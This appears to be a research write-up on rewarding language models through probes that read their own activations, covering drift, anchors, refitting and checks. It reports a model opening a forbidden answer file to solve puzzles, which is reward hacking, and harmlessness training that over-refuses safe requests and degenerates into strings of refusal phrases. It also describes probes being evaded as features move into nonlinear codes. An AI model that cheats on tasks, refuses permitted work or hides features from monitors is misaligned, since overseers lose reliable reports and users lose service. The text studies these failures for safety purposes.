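Each version ran for 150 updates with three random seeds. Without the penalty, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15 percent to 100 percent within ten updates. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. With a meaningful direction, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and by the end it solved 96 to 98 percent of the puzzles honestly. Attached, detached and frozen scores all produced this result. Simply discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

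The change carried over to chess puzzles that weren't used in training. The original model opened a forbidden file in 30 percent of attempts and solved 26 percent honestly, while every model trained with the penalty opened the file in at most 0.4 percent. The models trained using their own activations solved 48 to 60 percent honestly, compared with 71 percent for those trained with a frozen reader. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the frozen reader was also a separate, larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, with its own direction for the concept.

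Attaching the score did make a difference inside the network. At each checkpoint, the researchers passed the same saved attempts through the model and fitted a new probe. Because the text was fixed, any change in the probe's direction came from changes in the model's activations. After 150 updates with an attached score, the new direction had a cosine of 0.53 with the original one, an angle of about 58 degrees. In the other runs, the cosine was between 0.65 and 0.75, or roughly 41 to 49 degrees. The original probe also became much less accurate when the score was attached than in the other runs, though a newly fitted probe still worked well.

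The concept's direction therefore moved a long way in every run, including runs where a different model supplied the score. Letting the gradient flow through the reader that computes the score added to the movement, but most of it happened without that gradient.

### Harmful answers scored by a frozen copy

On Countdown, the internal score only adjusted a reward for solving the puzzle. In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues used it as the whole reward. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed for 50 updates, with 32 harmful requests per update. The frozen reader used the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe answers, measured in a copy of the model saved before training.

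The reward penalised each token for the harm detected in the tokens that followed it, with less weight on those further away. Short horizons worked best. With a horizon of about 1 to 10 tokens, typical harmfulness scores on one test were 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for 100 tokens. A long horizon also penalises the opening of an answer for harm that appears much later.

The table shows results on two sets of requests that the researchers didn't use to choose the checkpoints. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the other columns give the percentage of safe requests that the model answered.

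| Reader | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: safe requests answered | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.73 | 91 | 0.72 | 89 |
| Live, attached | 0.21 | 91 | 0.30 | 86 |
| Live, detached | 0.01 | 72 | 0.02 | 73 |
| Frozen copy | 0.01 | 67 | 0.03 | 81 |

Training with the frozen copy almost eliminated harmful answers, but both models refused more safe requests. Training with the live, detached reader worked about as well, so freezing made little difference to behaviour over 50 updates. The researchers refitted both live readers after every update, which may have helped the detached one stay accurate as the model changed.

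The attached reader reduced harm less but caused fewer refusals. It also used a different probe and a different loss, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of attaching. In a more informative comparison, Fel and colleagues used the same probe both ways. The original probe stayed nearly as accurate as before training when the reward was detached, but became much less accurate when the score was attached. Each setting had only one random seed, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

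A large change in the concept's direction doesn't always make the original probe fail. In Mistral, the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50 degrees under the frozen copy's reward, yet the original probe still worked. This is possible because the direction in which a concept changes the activations can differ from the direction that detects it best. Suppose the concept raises the second of two activations by 1, and the probe reads only that activation. If training makes the concept raise the first activation by 1.2 as well, the difference between the averages rotates by 50 degrees, but the probe's scores don't change. The angle alone can't show whether the original probe has failed, but it is a reason to test the probe on labelled text.

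Even with a frozen reader, longer training can produce text that scores well but is useless to people. Fel and colleagues continued training Mistral for 400 updates and Llama for 1,000. The original probe remained accurate and the harmfulness score stayed at 0.01, but the answers to harmful requests became moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases that filled the 256-token limit. Mistral answered only 40 percent of safe requests and Llama 58 percent. Fel and colleagues conclude that such runs still need a limit on answer length or on how far the model moves from the original.

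## Keeping the reading tied to its concept during training

A live reader's scores can drift, so anyone who uses them as a reward has to add something that keeps them tied to the concept. Spread terms are a natural first thing to try because they can stop representations from collapsing.

### Spread terms on scores

A spread term would penalize the reader's scores for varying too little across a batch, as VICReg does for each channel. This discourages giving every text the same score, but it doesn't determine which texts score high.

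Suppose a researcher has labelled four answers, the first two honest (1) and the last two dishonest (0). There are four ways to pair an honest answer with a dishonest one, and the last column shows the number of these pairs in which the honest answer scores higher.

| Scores | Variance | Average squared distance from the labels | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
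| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 of 4 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 of 4 |
| 6, 6, 5, 5 | 0.25 | 25 | 4 of 4 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 of 4 |

The second row reverses the meaning of every score but has the same variance as the first. A more elaborate spread term wouldn't distinguish the first three rows either, because they contain the same four numbers in different orders.

Variance also affects how fast the model learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning can be slow when the reward varies little among a model's answers, however accurate the reward is. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the gradient for the log-odds of A is p(1 − p) times the difference between their scores. At p = 0.5, scores of 1 and 0 give a gradient of 0.25, while scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give only 0.005, although A scores higher in both cases. Methods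 that divide the rewards by their standard deviation within each group correct for this, since both pairs of scores become +1 and −1, but they also amplify any noise in scores that are nearly equal.

### Labelled anchors

The squared distance in the table does depend on which answer gets which score. A researcher can therefore store some labelled texts, run them through the live model during training and add this distance to the loss. This anchor penalises both the reversed scores and the shift of 5. A loss that only checked the order of the pairs would miss the shift.

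A few labels can be enough to make self-generated targets useful. *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) introduced Mean Teacher, a method that BYOL without its predictor resembles. Its loss combines a classification loss on the labelled images with a consistency loss, which is the squared distance between the network's class probabilities for an image and those of a moving-average copy of the network, with different random noise applied to each. A constant output makes the consistency loss zero but misclassifies most of the labelled images.

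They tested it on 73,257 photographs of house-number digits. The table gives the error rate in percent when only some of the photographs had labels.

| Training | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 27.8 | 16.9 | 12.3 | 2.8 |
| Plus consistency with the live network | 9.7 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Plus consistency with a moving average | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

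Mean Teacher's consistency loss reduced errors by more than four fifths when only 0.3 percent of the photographs had labels. BYOL, a similar setup without labels, collapsed when Grill and colleagues removed its predictor. The datasets and networks differ, so the two results don't isolate the effect of the labels. But the predictor evidently helps prevent collapse in BYOL, as the labels do in Mean Teacher.

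The one-number example shows how the labels do it. Suppose the researcher knows the true x for some inputs and adds half the squared distance between the output and x, with weight γ. Once the moving average has caught up, the encoder's weight settles at

w = γ/((1 + s)γ + s)

For s = 0.25 this is 0.67 at γ = 1, 0.27 at γ = 0.1 and 0.04 at γ = 0.01. Any positive γ prevents total collapse, but a small one leaves the signal weak. The labels also determine the sign of w. A spread term is the same for w and −w, whereas the labelled term leads to the positive value from any starting point.

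Tarvainen and Valpola warn that the network's own targets may be wrong, and that if the consistency loss outweighs the labels, these targets prevent the network from learning anything new. They therefore raised the weight of the consistency loss from zero over the first 80 epochs. They also tried giving the network two outputs, one for each loss, and got poor results when they tied the outputs together too loosely. For a self-read reward, this suggests applying the labels to the same layer and reader that supply the reward.

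Training can also combine an anchor with a spread term. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) uses labels on a small subset of the training examples to position chosen concepts, and separate terms to control the overall geometry of the representation.

However, the labels have to come from outside the probe. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes training that instead rewards a model for having activations that a probe can reconstruct. The model can improve the match most easily by removing whatever the probe can't recover. Newly trained probes then fail as well, so the information is gone rather than moved. The paper compares this to collapse in methods such as SimSiam.

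Even with good labels, an anchor constrains the scores only on the labelled texts. The model could still get high scores with answers unlike any labelled example.

### Refitting the reader

Researchers can also use labelled examples to refit the reader at intervals as the activations move, rather than holding the scores in place. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps when they were not refitted. Undoing a rotation corrected only about half of the drift, and the rest required a more general linear transformation.

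Fel and colleagues tested refitting in an image classifier, where they aimed to suppress a concept instead of rewarding it. They trained the image encoder DINOv2 to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds on 2,066 images. Every landbird appeared over land and every waterbird over water, so a classifier could succeed on these images using only the background. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training reached 51.6 percent.

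The researchers found the background's direction in the activations by placing each of 64 birds on both a land and a water background, then subtracting the average activations for land from those for water. They penalised the classifier's output for depending on this direction. When they kept the direction fixed, training moved the background information to a different direction, where the penalty no longer applied. So they recomputed the direction from the same 128 images during training.

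With a refresh every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85 to about 95 percent after the first refresh and stayed there, averaged over ten random seeds. With a refresh every 5,000 steps, the classifier's dependence on the background grew back between refreshes, and accuracy dropped more sharply after each one. The ten-point rise compares accuracy before and after the first refresh within the same runs, so further training may account for some of it. The worse results with less frequent refreshes are stronger evidence that the timing matters.

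The refresh has to happen faster than the network re-encodes the concept. In a linear model, Fel and colleagues show that the new encoding grows in proportion to how strongly the concept correlates with the remaining task errors. Doubling the learning rate roughly halves the number of steps this growth takes, so a refresh interval of 50 steps should shrink to about 25. The interval of 50 worked with an encoder learning rate of 0.000001, so it isn't a general recommendation.

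The extra computation was small in this experiment. Running 128 images every 50 steps adds an average of fewer than three images per step, and these images don't require gradients. Refitting a probe on many long texts after every update would take much more computation. It takes more work to collect labelled pairs that differ in the concept and as little else as possible.

Refitting the probe greatly reduced harmfulness in a language model trained to be less harmful using the probe's score. After 50 updates, Fel and colleagues measured harmfulness of 0.53 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 with a fixed probe, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 with a probe refitted after every update. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* suggests this is likely because a fixed probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. But the models trained with the refitted probe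 answered only 36 to 52 percent of safe requests, so much of the improvement came with excessive refusal.

Refitting isn't always necessary. Fel and colleagues also trained OLMo-3-7B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which normally makes it more likely to give in when a user wrongly challenges a correct answer. Penalising the dependence on a direction for this behaviour prevented the increase whether they kept the direction fixed or refitted it. At the end of a run with refitting every ten steps, the original direction still ranked a reply that gave in above one that didn't with probability 0.93, down from 0.98.

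Very frequent refitting can cause a different problem. In a small simulated network, Fel and colleagues removed an unwanted feature's direction completely and recomputed that direction at different intervals. The table shows how much of the feature's variance new probes could explain:

| Steps between refits | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | What the network did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 90 to 93% | – | Rebuilt the feature in a linear form |
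| 10 or fewer | At most 1.4% | 99% | Used the feature through a nonlinear code |

With frequent refits, a linear reader would no longer detect the feature, although the network still used it. With slow refits, the rebuilt feature shared a direction with useful ones, so removing it again lowered accuracy to about 50 percent, below the 65 percent possible without the feature. This was a single run with complete removal of the feature, and a reward that encourages a concept exerts a different pressure. The result is still a good reason to include a nonlinear probe in the checks.

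Successful refitting doesn't guarantee that the concept stays readable either. In the bird experiment, the most accurate penalties at the last layer left the background undetectable even with a new nonlinear probe. This is harmless when the concept is an unwanted shortcut, but a reward based on a concept works only if the concept remains in the activations.

### Holding the representation near its starting point

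A researcher can also restrict the drift directly by adding to the loss the average squared distance between the network's current activations on some inputs and an earlier copy's activations on the same inputs.

Unlike a spread term, this penalty opposes rotation. In the earlier example with two coordinates, rotating every representation by an angle θ moves them by an average squared distance of 2(1 − cos θ) times their average squared length. That factor is 0.27 at 30 degrees, 1 at 60 degrees and 4 at 180 degrees. The penalty also opposes adding the same amount to every activation, but it opposes every other change too, including those the network needs in order to learn.

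Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, measured this trade-off. They trained a ResNet-18 on 20 tasks in sequence, each with five classes of ImageNet photographs, and mixed in stored examples from earlier tasks to prevent forgetting. After the first task, they saved the network's activations for a fixed set of photographs and penalised later departures from them. A stronger penalty reduced the drift and left accuracy on the first task stable, but it lowered accuracy on the new tasks.

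Without the penalty, the network's activations drifted steadily, but it still kept its accuracy on the first task. Drift is therefore mainly a problem for a reader that stays fixed.

A weak anchor can be useful. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to score answers, using preference labels from a much smaller model. They added a penalty to keep its last-layer activations close to those of a frozen copy. The table shows the large model's accuracy minus the small model's, in percentage points.

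| Training | Same dataset | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Anchor on the last layer | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Anchor on middle layers | 2.1 | 4.4 | 8.2 |

Of the three anchor weights tested (0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001), the smallest worked best on every dataset, and the ideal weight may be smaller still. In one run, the anchor slowed training by about 14 percent because the frozen copy also has to process each answer. The anchor didn't always help. With a Qwen model trained on the same dataset, accuracy on Anthropic Helpful stayed 2.6 points below the small model's.

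Le and colleagues measured whether the scores transferred to new data, and didn't test whether an old probe could still read its concept. Their results are good evidence that a strong anchor is harmful, but only indirect evidence that a weak one keeps a probe accurate.

A narrower penalty would restrict only the reader's score on the stored texts and leave the activations free to change in other directions. This is equivalent to a labelled anchor that uses the original model's scores as labels. It needs no new labelling and should interfere less with learning, but it preserves the original reader's mistakes.

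### Checking the reader during training

None of these additions removes the need to check the reader while training continues. The following procedure separates changes in the text from changes in the activations:

1. Before training, set aside labelled texts that play no part in fitting, refitting or anchoring the reader. Use the same texts at every check.
2. At each checkpoint, run these texts through the live model and the frozen original, and apply the original reader to both sets of activations. Then do the same with answers that the live model has just written.
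3. Fit a new linear reader to the live model's activations on some of the labelled texts, and test it on the others. If it fails, try a nonlinear reader and then another layer.
4. Measure the behaviour without using the model's activations, for example by counting how often it opens a forbidden file or by having people judge its answers. Also record side effects, such as refusals of safe requests and unusually long answers.

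The labelled texts need to be prepared carefully. When Fel and colleagues tested whether a model gives in to wrong challenges, they used different questions from those used to find the direction. They split the questions into fitting, calibration and test sets before creating any labels. Each pair of replies followed the same conversation, and only one reply gave in. The reader received only the tokens before the final answer letter, so it couldn't rely on the letter.

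The prompt and the position of the text should also stay the same. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) tested a probe on a language model before and after adapting the model's prompt. The probe scored 0.77 to 0.83 before and 0.16 to 0.73 after. Adding padding of the same length caused a similar drop, so the probe's failure wasn't evidence that the adaptation had moved the concept. Similarly, a comparison run without the internal reward shows how much the activations drift anyway during training.

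The average score is not enough for these comparisons. In the table with four answers, the first three rows all average 0.5. A researcher should also record how well the scores separate the labelled examples and whether a fixed threshold still works. The main patterns are:

| Result | Likely meaning | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Live and frozen scores agree, new answers score higher, and behaviour improves | The answers have changed as intended | Whether the improvement extends to untested kinds of input |
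| Live scores rise on the fixed texts, while frozen scores for new answers and behaviour don't improve | The activations have shifted without better answers | Whether the reward caused the shift |
| The original reader fails, but a new linear reader works | The concept is still readable in a different form | Whether the reward moved it or other training did |
| Linear readers fail, but a nonlinear reader works | The layer holds the concept in a nonlinear form | Whether the model uses that information |
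| Every reader fails | The concept may be missing from the tested layers, or the readers may need more examples | Whether the behaviour has disappeared |
| Frozen scores for new answers rise, but behaviour doesn't improve | The model may be writing text that the reader rates too highly | Whether the outside measure is missing a real improvement |

The remedy depends on how the reader fails. If a new linear reader works where the original fails, refitting can restore the reading, although faster drift requires more frequent refits or a lower learning rate. If only a nonlinear reader works, more frequent linear refits could make the problem worse. If the reader scores new answers too high, refitting it on the old examples probably won't help, because they don't include the kind of text it misjudges. The researcher needs to label some of the new answers, add them to the fitting set and keep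 others aside for the next check.
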